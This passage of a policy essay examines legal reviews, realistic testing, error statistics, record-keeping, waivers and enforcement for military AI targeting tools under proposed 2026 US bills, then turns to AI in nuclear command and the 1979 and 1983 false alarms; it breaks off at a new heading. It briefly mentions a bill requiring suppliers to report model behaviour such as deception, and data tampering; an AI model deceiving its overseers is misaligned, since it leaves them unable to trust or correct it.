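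A lawyer can review a rifle largely from its specifications and ballistic tests. An autonomous weapon is partly responsible for distinguishing a tank from a bus, so the lawyer also has to know how well it can do that where the army plans to use it. Suppliers often treat test data as a trade secret, so a buyer may need to write access to it into the contract.

Published counts of states that conduct these reviews have generally been around 20 or lower, a small fraction of the states that have ratified the Protocol. The true number may be higher, since the counts depend on what governments disclose. Ratification also doesn't reliably show which states conduct reviews. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974.

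The Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews, and most keep them secret. A review may describe what a weapon fails to recognise, which would help an enemy hide from it. Governments also treat legal advice as confidential so that their lawyers will write frankly. These are good reasons to withhold the reviews, but outsiders then can't tell whether a review was careful or a formality. A government could at least publish its procedure, the number of reviews it conducts, and how many end in restrictions or rejection, without revealing a weapon's weaknesses.

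### Whether targeting software counts as a weapon

Target-recommendation software does not fire anything, so a government could argue that Article 36 does not apply to it. The missile that hits the target has already had its own review, and radios, maps and intelligence databases also contribute to attacks. If lawyers had to review every such tool, they would have less time for the dangerous ones.

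But the article covers more than weapons. It also covers a "method of warfare", which is a way of conducting hostilities, and software that proposes whom to attack can change how an army fights more than a new missile would. The better reading is that a tool needs review when its normal output is a proposed target or a ranking of targets. That test would cover a tool like Lavender, as +972's sources described it, but not a map. States have not agreed on this reading, so a drafter should write it into the rule.

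The American drafts treat targeting software differently. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the bill by Senators Coons and Reed, would require a preliminary legal review before prototyping and an updated one before fielding. Like section 1647, it exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so it may not cover a headquarters targeting program. Schiff's bill would exempt systems from its legal and senior reviews, but not from its testing rules, if their only purpose is to identify potential targets. A tool that also ranked the targets would lose that exemption.

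A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* expressly covers such tools, listing "operational planning, target development, weaponeering [choosing the munition for a target], or engagement recommendation" among their uses. But the draft does not expressly require a legal review of them.

### Testing in realistic conditions

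Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. Software may meet a specification to recognise tanks in a set of photographs and still fail to recognise tanks hidden under branches. Armed forces therefore also run operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the system in conditions close to combat.

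In a realistic test, one team plays the enemy, watches what the software misses, and adapts by adding decoys, repainting vehicles or jamming the data link. The test also needs realistic civilian behavior, because a driver who panics and speeds away from a drone may look like a fighter escaping. Schiff's bill calls for tests to realistically represent civilians' "presence, activities, actions, and reactions".

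Tests of a recommendation tool have to include the officers who will use it, since automation bias can lead them to approve its mistakes. Schiff's bill is weak on this point because it provides only that tests "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. A programme could skip those checks and still comply, so the bill should use "shall include" instead.

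Commanders can object that no army can rebuild a crowded city for every new system, and that delay leaves soldiers with older and possibly worse equipment. Simulation helps, but it covers only situations its designers thought of. The House subcommittee's draft would help somewhat by requiring a directory of American test sites and permitting regional test hubs. Officials choosing the locations would have to consider whether each is suitable for simulating realistic threats and environmental conditions.

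Project Maven's early results show why test conditions matter. In tests, the software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Just Security repeated these figures in 2026, but they appear to come from an early 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson about work by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Because they describe old software, they are weak evidence of how Maven performs now. The 98.8 percent figure that Wesley and Poynton cite comes from other recognition tasks, so it does not measure Maven's improvement.

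A failure as large as the one in snow can be hard to see in an average. If one test image in ten showed snow, software that scored 30 percent on those images and 63 percent on the rest would still average about 60 percent. The published Maven figures also give only the share of tanks that the software identified, not how often it raised false alarms, such as mistaking a bus for a tank.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this kind of weakness brittleness, a rapid decline in performance outside the conditions a model learned from. A change that a person would think irrelevant can cause it. They also warn that developers can make it worse by repeatedly adjusting a model to do well in one test setting, which raises its scores there but reduces its performance elsewhere. Testers can guard against this by withholding some sites and images from the developers until the final test.

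### What a perfect score proves

Take an invented example in which a system completes 300 independent trials without an error. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because a system that fails occasionally can have a lucky run. If p is the true error rate, the probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Testers look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

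(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01.

If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is no higher than about 1 percent. A single error in those trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. When there are no errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate limit, so showing an error rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 error-free trials.

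One percent may be too high, since it would mean 20 errors over 2,000 targets.

The result also holds only for the conditions tested. If 30 of the 300 trials took place in snow, the upper limit on the error rate in snow is about 10 percent, and if none did, the test gives no limit for snow at all. The trials must also be independent. Three hundred video frames of the same ten vehicles are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without an error leave an upper limit of about 26 percent. A drafter should therefore require a number of independent trials for each condition in the intended use, not only a total.

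### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong in most of its alerts

Now suppose an army uses software to look for fighters among the people in a town, again with invented numbers. The software flags 90 percent of the fighters it scans (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). Fighters make up 1 percent of the people scanned.

| Of 10,000 people scanned | Flagged | Not flagged |
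|---|---|---|
| 100 fighters | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 others | 495 | 9,405 |

The software flags 585 people, of whom 90 are fighters, so about 15 percent of its alerts are correct. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because a small error rate applies to a very large group of people who are not fighters.

Testers could easily miss this in a laboratory. If they used equal numbers of fighters and other people, about 95 percent of the same software's alerts would be correct. Test reports should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately, and estimate the share of alerts that would be correct in the population where the army intends to use the tool.

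A second check between an alert and any attack would help. If a separate source had the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to the software's, about 77 percent of the people flagged by both would be fighters, so nearly one in four would still be misidentified. For 90 percent of its alerts to be correct without a second source, the software would need a specificity of about 99.9 percent.

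### Setting a pass mark

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to a measurable standard. According to Just Security, it would require the Pentagon to show that a system's error rate is no higher than that of trained human operators doing similar work. But this requirement applies only when the Pentagon seeks to waive the bill's ban on lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgment, so a weapon that complied with the ban would not have to meet the error-rate requirement.

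Schiff's bill would apply to more systems. It would require testers to verify that a system "functions as anticipated" in realistic environments, against adaptive adversaries and among civilians. The testing standard in the Senate committee's draft defence act, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, also includes realistic environments and adaptive adversaries but does not mention civilians. A separate review under that draft would have to consider risks to "nontargets", but tests without civilians cannot show how often the software mistakes them for targets.

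Neither text sets a maximum error rate. Both ask that systems be robust enough "to minimize failures", but a developer who anticipated errors in a tenth of cases could argue that a system with that error rate functioned as anticipated. Congress has a fair reason to avoid a single limit, since an acceptable error rate for attacking radars at sea would be far too high in a town. It could instead require officials to record a limit for each intended use before testing begins, because they may otherwise be tempted to choose one that the system has already met.

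### What a comparison with human error conceals

Supporters of Slotkin's approach can argue that software only needs to perform as well as the people it replaces. That is a good reason to measure human performance, but a single error rate leaves out much of what matters.

An overall error rate treats all errors as equal. In a test with 50 tanks and 50 buses, soldiers might miss nine tanks and mistake one bus for a tank, while the software misses one tank and mistakes nine buses for tanks. Both have an error rate of 10 percent, but the software would attack nine times as many buses. In the town example, software that never flagged anyone would be wrong only about the 100 fighters. Its error rate would be 1 percent, compared with about 5 percent for the classifier. The pass mark therefore needs separate limits for missed targets and for attacks on the wrong people or objects.

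The comparison also depends on which humans take part. Rested analysts with an hour per image will set a higher standard than exhausted ones with 20 seconds. For a recommendation tool, the useful comparison is between officers who use it and similar officers who don't, with both groups given the same time and evidence.

An army that makes more decisions can make more errors even if its error rate falls. Software that halves the error rate but lets a headquarters attack ten times as many targets would lead to five times as many errors. A commander could argue that those attacks might shorten the war and save lives overall, but the error rate alone would not show whether they did.

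Copies of the same software also tend to fail together. Soldiers differ in eyesight, training and habits, so their mistakes are usually scattered, but a thousand drones running one model may all misread the same paint pattern on the same day. Suppose each drone makes one decision a day and the average error rate is 1 percent. If the errors were independent, about ten drones would be wrong on a typical day. If every drone instead failed only in a weather condition that occurs one day in a hundred, there would be a thousand errors on that day and none on the other 99. An enemy who discovered the cause of such failures could try to trigger them.

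Testers can look for failures that copies of a model share by running the same difficult case on many copies and by having a team playing the adversary search for tricks that work repeatedly. Commanders can limit the damage from such failures by releasing a new model to a few units first, or by using different models to check each other. Different models may still share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same data.

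### Repeating the work after changes

Software changes much faster than most weapons. The House subcommittee's draft sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, although they would still have to meet existing testing requirements. The draft would also order the department to write procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models, data or how forces use them. A fast update can improve safety by correcting a dangerous fault, but it may also introduce a new one, so developers cannot assume that earlier test results still apply.

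Schiff's bill would require a new review of a modified system if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "materially differ" from those already approved. The list usefully covers changes in the world as well as in the code. But the word "materially" leaves programme managers room to decide that a change is minor.

The Coons-Reed bill would make a verification valid for three years and automatically extend it to any "substantially similar variant". A retrained model may behave differently from the old one even if its design, name and purpose are the same, so similarity is a poor test of whether the verification should still apply. The expiry date is useful because it forces a review even when nobody reports a change, but a commercial model may go through several versions in three years. The bill would also let one official postpone the updated legal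 review for more than a year when the military deploys a system in a real conflict, which is when an unlawful system could do the most harm.

A better trigger is a change in behaviour. Before each release, testers could run the old and new versions on the same hidden set of cases and compare the results in every approved condition. They would have to replace some cases regularly, or developers would gradually learn to pass them. The following rules would put this into practice.

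| Change | New tests | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Correction to a menu or label | Brief check that operators still understand the display | No |
| Retrained model, same use | Full comparison with the old version | If errors increase in any approved condition |
| New type of target | Full tests for that target | Yes |
| Move from farmland to a town | Full tests among civilians | Yes |
| New enemy decoys | Tests against the decoys | If the decoys increase attacks on the wrong targets |
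| Removal of a human approval step | Full tests without that step | Yes |

A system's performance can also deteriorate when nobody has changed its software, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues call drift. For example, an enemy may buy new trucks, or displaced families may start using roads that only soldiers used before. Periodic retests on recent data and failure reports from the units using the system can catch some of this.

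Systems already in service need their own rule. Schiff's bill would give the Pentagon 180 days after the act takes effect to review them, and would stop the use of any that the secretary could not certify. It then calls for a justification for continued use while engineers fix the problem, which seems to contradict the ban. A drafter should choose between the two, perhaps by allowing continued use only in conditions where recent tests show the system is safe.

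### Who conducts the tests

The people who build or buy a weapon usually want it to pass its tests. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to give the Pentagon a tester independent of the armed services' programmes. The Senate committee's draft would make this office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI meet its testing standard.

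The Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In May 2025, Hegseth had already ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, arguing that much of its work was redundant. The services have their own test agencies, so operational testing would continue, but fewer independent people would check the results just as Congress was considering giving the office more systems to assess. The budget had not been settled by mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had only a draft of the defence spending bill.

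The Senate's draft defence act could also weaken the office's role. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the commander of a proposed robotics command would become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. That commander would know what troops need and could arrange tests quickly. But the Arms Control Association reports that the same command would be responsible for using the systems in operations, so it would be judging weapons it wanted to use.

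Congress could let the new command run the tests but require the independent office to approve the test plan, see all the data and write a report. It could also forbid fielding until that report was complete. A shortage of testers would then delay new weapons, which would give the Pentagon a reason to fund the office properly. But the Pentagon might ask for more waivers instead of hiring more testers.

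## Keeping records, limiting exceptions and enforcing the rules

Even well-tested software will sometimes contribute to a mistaken attack, and someone then has to work out why. In a hypothetical case, an army's targeting software proposes a disused cold store on the edge of a town, classifying it as a workshop for attack drones. A captain approves the target after four minutes, and an aircraft destroys the building, killing fourteen civilians inside. They had fled fighting elsewhere and moved in three weeks earlier, but the satellite image behind the proposal was five weeks old. Engineers had installed a new version of the model two nights before the strike.

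### What investigators would need

Investigators could use these records to tell whether the fault lay in the image, the new model, the captain's screen, her workload or her orders, each of which calls for a different remedy.

| Record | In the cold-store strike | What investigators could check |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and their dates | A satellite image five weeks old | Whether newer evidence existed |
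| Model version | The one installed two nights earlier | Whether the old version would have proposed the same target |
| Output and confidence | "Drone workshop", 0.71 | Whether the score was unusually low |
| What the operator saw | A red outline marked "high confidence", with no image date | Whether the display hid the doubt |
| Time taken | Four minutes, with eleven proposals waiting | Whether she had time to look further |
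| Reasons and objections | "Matches known workshops"; a sergeant had asked for a newer image | Why she approved, and who disagreed |
| Observed harm | Video of a collapsed roof; a hospital's report of fourteen dead | Whether the army knew whom it had killed |

A version number is little use if the supplier has deleted that version, so the army has to keep a working copy. Investigators can then run the same image through the old and new models. They also need the original output, because some models give different answers to the same input. A score of 0.71 means a 71 percent chance of being right only if testers have found that about 71 in every 100 proposals with that score are correct.

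The captain should record her reasons before the strike, because knowing the outcome could influence how she explains her decision. The army should also keep records of the proposals that officers reject so that auditors can calculate how often officers refuse.

Commanders can object that paperwork slows operations, but software can automatically record everything up to the time taken, so the captain has to type only a sentence or two. They can also object that captured logs would teach an enemy how the army finds targets, a risk that encryption reduces. Keeping records is harder for a loitering munition, because it destroys its own log when it explodes. Its operators can record the model version, search area and target list before launch, but the record of what the munition detected is lost unless it transmits the data before exploding.

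### What the 2026 proposals would leave unanswered

Senator Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would impose the most specific record-keeping duty, requiring records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" detailed enough for a later review of compliance. Investigators would probably learn the image's age and when the captain approved the target. They might not learn what her screen showed or why she agreed, and the duty does not cover what happened to the people in the building. The bill's exemptions for non-weapons and for tools that only identify targets may also exclude her software.

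Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* expressly covers target recommendation. Before a senior official could approve a tool that does this for operations, the Pentagon would need logs and record retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". But the bill does not list what the logs must contain, and the requirement applies only "as appropriate to the application". An official could accept a log of approvals and times that left out the image, the score and the screen. Senator Kelly's bill, as Just Security describes it, would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions. That would stop staff from deleting the captain's reasons, but it would not help if she never wrote any.

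Incident repositories are meant to reveal patterns across many units. Schiff would have the Pentagon's independent test office run one for incidents, failures and unintended behaviour, and section 1647 of the Senate committee's draft defence act would create another. The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development to operation, according to MeriTalk. Each depends on someone recognising that an incident has occurred. In the cold-store strike, the software ran normally, the captain followed the procedure and the bomb hit its target, so her unit could honestly file the attack as a success. Just Security finds that few of the proposals specifically require reports of civilian harm or overreliance on the software. A credible report of civilian deaths from any source should therefore be enough to open an entry, even without proof of a malfunction.

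Gillibrand would also make suppliers of the most advanced models report theft, hacking or corrupted data within 72 hours, and newly discovered vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour such as deception within seven days. If an enemy had tampered with the model's training data, the supplier's report might explain the cold-store strike. An out-of-date image would probably not count as a reportable incident unless the Defense Secretary decided it did.

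Under Schiff's bill, the designated commander who would answer for the strike is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, that could be a four-star general who had never heard of the cold store. Investigators would still not know who had seen the sergeant's request for a newer image. A better rule would designate both the officer who authorised the strike and the superior who set the conditions for it. This would also narrow the responsibility gap, because both would know their duties in advance.

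The sergeant is the person most likely to use a whistleblower channel. Schiff's bill would let personnel report concerns about AI to oversight officials, anonymously "when appropriate", but it withdraws confidentiality from "significant misconduct, including violations of law". This exception may be meant for misconduct by the person reporting, but as written it could also expose a sergeant who reports someone else's unlawful strike. The bill should say whose misconduct the exception covers.

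A records clause that answers all the questions in the table might read:

> The department must keep a record of every target that software proposes, whether or not anyone attacks it. The record must include the input data and their dates, a working copy of the model, the model's output and confidence, an image of the operator's screen, how long the decision took, and any reasons and objections that staff gave beforehand. After an attack, the department must add every report of civilian harm, from any source. The unit must send a copy to an office outside its chain of command within [number] days. Nobody may waive this duty.

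### What the exceptions allow

An exception can matter more than the rule it modifies. The table compares the main exceptions by who decides, what evidence they rely on, how long the exception lasts and who is told about it.

| Exception | Who decides | Evidence | Duration | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's waiver for lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment | The Defense Secretary personally | Written certification, including a comparison with human error | Up to a year, renewable | Congress, within five days afterwards |
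| Coons and Reed's exemption for weapons that nobody monitors continuously | The Secretary, unless a defence committee objects | A completed review and a finding that the weapon is "safer and more reliable" | No end date | The defence committees, which have 30 days to object |
| House bill's exemption for missile defence | Nobody, case by case | None for each use | As long as the verification duty | Nobody, for each use |
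| Gillibrand's delayed notice | The Secretary | A statement of "extraordinary circumstances" | Up to 48 hours after first deployment | The armed services committees |
| Senate draft act's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment | Nobody can waive it | None | None | Nobody |

Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* forbids the Secretary to delegate the waiver decision, which makes one politically visible person responsible. It does not define "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States". A war would qualify, and a secretary could argue that a rival's weapons programme does too. The bill allows a renewal of up to a year but does not limit the number of renewals, so a waiver might continue indefinitely.

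Another weakness of the certification is that its comparison with human operators counts only results "inconsistent with commander intent". The cold-store strike would count as a success on that measure, because the commander intended to destroy that building. Slotkin's notice to Congress must also include test results on misidentified targets, and adding the same words to the certification would fix the problem.

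The Office of Senator Chris Coons announced in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) that the Coons-Reed bill would require operators to retain the ability to monitor and manually deactivate autonomous systems. The announcement doesn't mention the bill's exemption for weapons that no human continuously monitors, which applies if the Secretary finds them safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous supervision. After passing one review, these weapons would be exempt from the duties on monitoring and deactivation, the new verification every three years, and the bill's testing standard. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment would still apply.

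"Safer" could refer to civilians or to the soldiers using the weapon. A drone that needs no operator nearby is safer for its crew even if it misidentifies more buildings. The text also has no rule for what the Secretary should do if no supervised alternative has been verified, which would leave nothing to compare the weapon with.

The committees' power to object might not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and a single committee has a weaker claim to that power. A secretary could treat an objection as advice and field the weapon anyway. A law prohibiting the weapon until Congress passed another law approving it would be easier to defend in court.

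The missile-defence exemption in the House bill by Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs is reasonable in principle, but such a class is hard to define. Schiff's version requires that death or serious injury not be reasonably foreseeable, and covers systems used "exclusively" against incoming munitions. It then lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate item. The drafters presumably meant defences against drones, but the sentence as written exempts the drones themselves. A class exemption can also carry conditions. Under Gillibrand's bill, missile defences would need legal review and realistic tests, and the Secretary would have to certify them to Congress 30 days before fielding.

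Gillibrand's delayed notice is the least dangerous of these exceptions because it suspends none of the safeguards on the weapon itself. Normally the Pentagon would notify Congress 15 days before it first deploys a category of high-consequence AI. The word "category" may weaken this duty more than the delay does, because once the Pentagon had notified Congress about target-recommendation tools in general, it could argue that the captain's software needed no separate notice.

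The Senate committee kept Slotkin's prohibition in its draft defence act but dropped her waiver. Just Security considers the committee's version stronger, but that is true only if "appropriate" human judgment has a firm meaning. Under Slotkin's bill, a secretary who wants to use a weapon with too little human judgment must sign a certification and tell Congress. Under the committee's text, officials could decide that the same weapon involves appropriate human judgment, and the prohibition would not require them to tell anyone. Removing the waiver can therefore hide exceptions if the rule is vague. The committee considered the bill in closed session, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), so its reasons are hard to discover.

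### Flexibility in war

The argument for waivers is that lawmakers may not foresee every situation. Suppose an enemy jams every radio link along a front, and the only drones that still work are ones nobody can supervise. If the law banned them outright, soldiers could die while Congress debated an amendment. Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a one-page summary of their bill, warn that failing to field AI rapidly "risks ceding decisive military advantage". Allowing waivers with conditions may also be more honest than keeping a ban that officials evade by stretching its definitions.

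Critics reply that a rule for war has to apply during war. Nearly any war is an extraordinary circumstance, so a waiver on that ground could leave the rule in force mainly in peacetime. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that national security bills often include waivers, but that he would prefer to require a vote in Congress before forces use weapons that could kill civilians with little human intervention. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills very strict, but conceded that a determined Pentagon will always find a way around Congress.

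Gillibrand's bill has a procedure close to what Chappell wants. The Pentagon could ask to use an otherwise forbidden autonomous weapon, explaining why weapons under closer human control cannot do the job. Congress would have to name the weapon and its mission in a joint resolution, and the approval would expire after three years. Members would have 30 days to introduce the resolution, and a committee could hold it for another 20, so it might take about seven weeks to reach a vote.

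That is too slow for the jammed front but quick enough for most other cases. A drafter could let the Secretary waive the rule once for 60 days, with notice within 48 hours, and require a congressional vote for anything longer. This would cover an emergency and prevent a series of renewals. Giving Congress the decision does mean that commanders might lose a useful weapon if it fails to act.

### Who can enforce the rules inside a state

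The anthropologist Roberto González asked in Responsible Statecraft what penalties military personnel would face for breaking these laws. The bills mostly leave penalties to existing institutions.

Congress's strongest power is over money. It can forbid the Pentagon to spend money on a weapon that has skipped its review, which stops the weapon before it harms anyone. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money without authority, but almost nobody has been prosecuted under it. In 2014 the Pentagon transferred five Taliban detainees from Guantánamo without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a spending law required. Congress's auditors found that the department had broken both that law and the Antideficiency Act, but prosecutors charged nobody. Congress's control over spending is weakened further because parts of the defence budget are classified. Spending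 on software is also hard to isolate, since a new targeting model may arrive as an update to a programme that Congress has already funded.

Reports to Congress are less demanding but also less effective. Schiff's bill would require a report every six months on incidents involving civilian casualties, so members might learn of the cold-store strike long after the army had repeated the mistake. They could then hold hearings or block nominations, but they could not discuss classified details with voters. The notices Slotkin proposes would be unclassified with an optional classified annex, a sensible default. Under Gillibrand's proposal, requests for permission to use a forbidden weapon would put the main justification in a classified annex, so the public could follow the vote but not see the main reasons for it.

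An inspector general investigates a department from within and reports to its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and could compare the captain's log with the hospital's report. But the office can only recommend discipline or changes in procedure. The law also lets the Defense Secretary block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, as long as Congress is notified within 30 days. The office's independence depends partly on the president. Donald Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025 without the advance notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

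Military discipline applies to the people who make the decisions. American service members commit an offence if they disobey a lawful order or are derelict in their duties. A new rule will be easier to enforce if the Pentagon must issue it as a binding order and state that violations are punishable, because otherwise the captain could say she had only ignored guidance.

Past cases suggest that punishment would be mild. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members administratively but brought no criminal charges. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, the military punished nobody, because investigators had found honest errors and no violation of the law. One argument for leniency is that people who fear prison for honest mistakes may hide evidence that could prevent the next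 one. Drafters can allow for this by treating mistaken identifications leniently and the deletion or falsification of records severely.

American courts seldom examine such strikes. Relatives of the people in the cold store could at least show a personal injury. But the federal government cannot be sued without its consent, and the main statute that gives consent excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from wartime combat. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess military operations. After American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, its owners sued over the government's claim that the plant had links to terrorism. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010 because it raised a political question. If a case did go further, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold the logs.

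Judges have reason to hold back, because they see a battle long afterwards, often without the intelligence that commanders had, and because a lawsuit over every strike could make officers dangerously cautious. But if courts will not review the cold-store strike, the quality of the military's own inquiry matters much more. Keeping a copy of the records outside the unit would help, because a captain's superiors may want to protect themselves as well as her.

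### The staff who look for civilian harm

To fill in the last row of the records table, someone has to find out who was in the building. From 2021, the Pentagon developed offices and procedures to anticipate, investigate and respond to civilian harm. Their resources have fallen drastically since early 2025, according to Just Security, although the legal and policy frameworks remain intact on paper. The Trump administration has also cut the resources for reviewing strikes afterwards.

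In the cold-store strike, the captain's unit has a video of a collapsed roof, and the hospital has a list of the dead. Unless the army has staff to receive that list and match it to the time and place of the attack, its records could still show no civilian casualties. The developers would then have no reason to correct the software, and might count the strike as a correct identification when they build later versions.

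Kelly's bill would require a civilian-harm office within the Pentagon's policy staff, so that the office couldn't be abolished by memo. A separate office would help because commanders have limited time and may not want to find mistakes in their own operations, although the Pentagon can argue that their existing legal duty to protect civilians makes it unnecessary. Just Security points out that this provision has no link to the bill's AI rules, and that none of the Senate bills systematically requires a civilian-harm assessment before the military deploys an AI system. The bills also don't require a review after an AI-assisted strike harms civilians. Congress could link the office to the AI rules by giving it access to the strike logs and the power to open an entry in the incident repository.

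### Transfers abroad

An American company or the Pentagon might supply the same software to an allied army. If that army then bombed the cold store, the records would be on its own servers, where an American inspector general could not reach them. General arms-export law covers many weapons and some military software, but Just Security finds no AI-specific equivalent of the risk-based standards that the United States applies to transfers of conventional arms. It calls the rules on military AI largely unclear.

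The US government has mostly used export controls to keep advanced AI from competitors, for example by restricting chips. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by withdrawing them for everyone. Those controls determine who gets access, but a rule on transfers would also have to cover how permitted buyers use the software.

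Allies may resent such conditions, and some could turn to Chinese suppliers that ask for none. The United States has more influence over software than over a missile it has already delivered, because targeting tools need regular updates and often run on the supplier's servers. A transfer agreement could require the buyer to keep the same records, report civilian harm to the supplier's government, and use the tool only in conditions where it has passed its tests. If the buyer hid a strike like the one on the cold store, Washington could suspend the updates.

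## How AI in nuclear command could raise or lower the risk of war

Most safeguards on targeting software rely on an army being able to study a mistaken strike and do better next time, but a government that launches nuclear weapons on a false alarm may not get another chance. AI could make such a launch more or less likely, depending on which step of nuclear command it is used in and what it replaces.

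### From sensor to order

Suppose a satellite detects the heat of what looks like a missile leaving its silo in Russia. The missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. Officers compare the satellite's signal with radar data and other intelligence. If they take the alert seriously, they call the president and present prepared responses. An order to launch then goes down a chain of people who check that it is authentic and pass it to the crews. The Navy's E-6B aircraft, for example, relay orders to submarines and can control the launch of land-based missiles from the air, according to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*.

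AI could enter at any of these steps, or earlier, when planners choose targets and technicians maintain the missiles.

| Step | What AI could do | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tell missile launches from fires, sunlight and space rockets | No confirmed use |
| Fusing intelligence | Combine satellite, radar and other data into one assessment | US commanders say AI helps them analyse large data streams, without naming the task |
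| Options for leaders | Draft and compare possible responses | Developers are building such tools for national security officials; no confirmed nuclear use |
| Communications | Detect intruders and route messages around damaged links | Cybersecurity work under way in the United States |
| Targeting | Plan the best flight path for a cruise missile | A possible use |
| Delivery systems | Predict which missile parts will fail | A possible use |

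The evidence on how AI in nuclear command affects the risk of war is thin at every step. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, finds that nobody outside government knows how any state uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command. The firmest official statement comes from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Its commander, Admiral Richard Correll, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He mentioned interpreting "vast data streams", which could mean missile warning or logistics. Correll has also listed integrating AI among the tasks in the current modernisation of nuclear forces, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

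Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, analysts who have followed the subject for years, write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further, claiming that AI is increasingly entering the systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch. That claim rests on the magazine's own reading of government documents, contracts and commanders' remarks, so it needs checking before drafters rely on it.

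The most speculative use of AI in nuclear command is a machine that decides to launch by itself. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system mentioned in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi. By most accounts, Perimeter could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership stopped answering. It needed no machine learning, and the final decision to launch was still left to people.

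Several governments have promised to leave the final decision to use nuclear weapons to people, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a system that would satisfy such a promise and still be dangerous. Software processes the sensor data, classifies it as evidence of an attack, and gives the leader a confident recommendation, with no human involved before that point. The leader then decides using only the information the software supplied, and automation bias makes the recommendation harder to reject.

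### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had loaded a training tape, which simulated an attack, into the operational system. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

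*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating all the warning data would "almost certainly" have treated the tape as a real attack, because a realistic tape reproduces everything the sensors would show. That depends on where engineers connect the AI. If it read only the headquarters computer, it would have received only the simulated attack. With its own link to the radar sites, it would also have received their real data, and comparing the two could have exposed the tape, which is how the officers caught the mistake.

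On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of an article by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*, credits Petrov alone with preventing a possible catastrophe. Nobody can know whether he did, because his job was to advise his superiors, who might have waited for radar to confirm the launches anyway.

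Both cases show that warning systems can fail in ways their designers did not expect. People caught both failures using knowledge from outside the faulty system. Neither system used machine learning, so the cases are not evidence that AI causes false alarms. Petrov relied on an idea of what a nuclear attack would look like. A model would have to learn that from simulations, because no country has sensor data from a real nuclear missile attack. But a model trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm.

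The cases are also weak evidence that people are reliable, because if officers had believed one of these alarms and a war had followed, there might be no historians left to study it.

### Why a second check may add little

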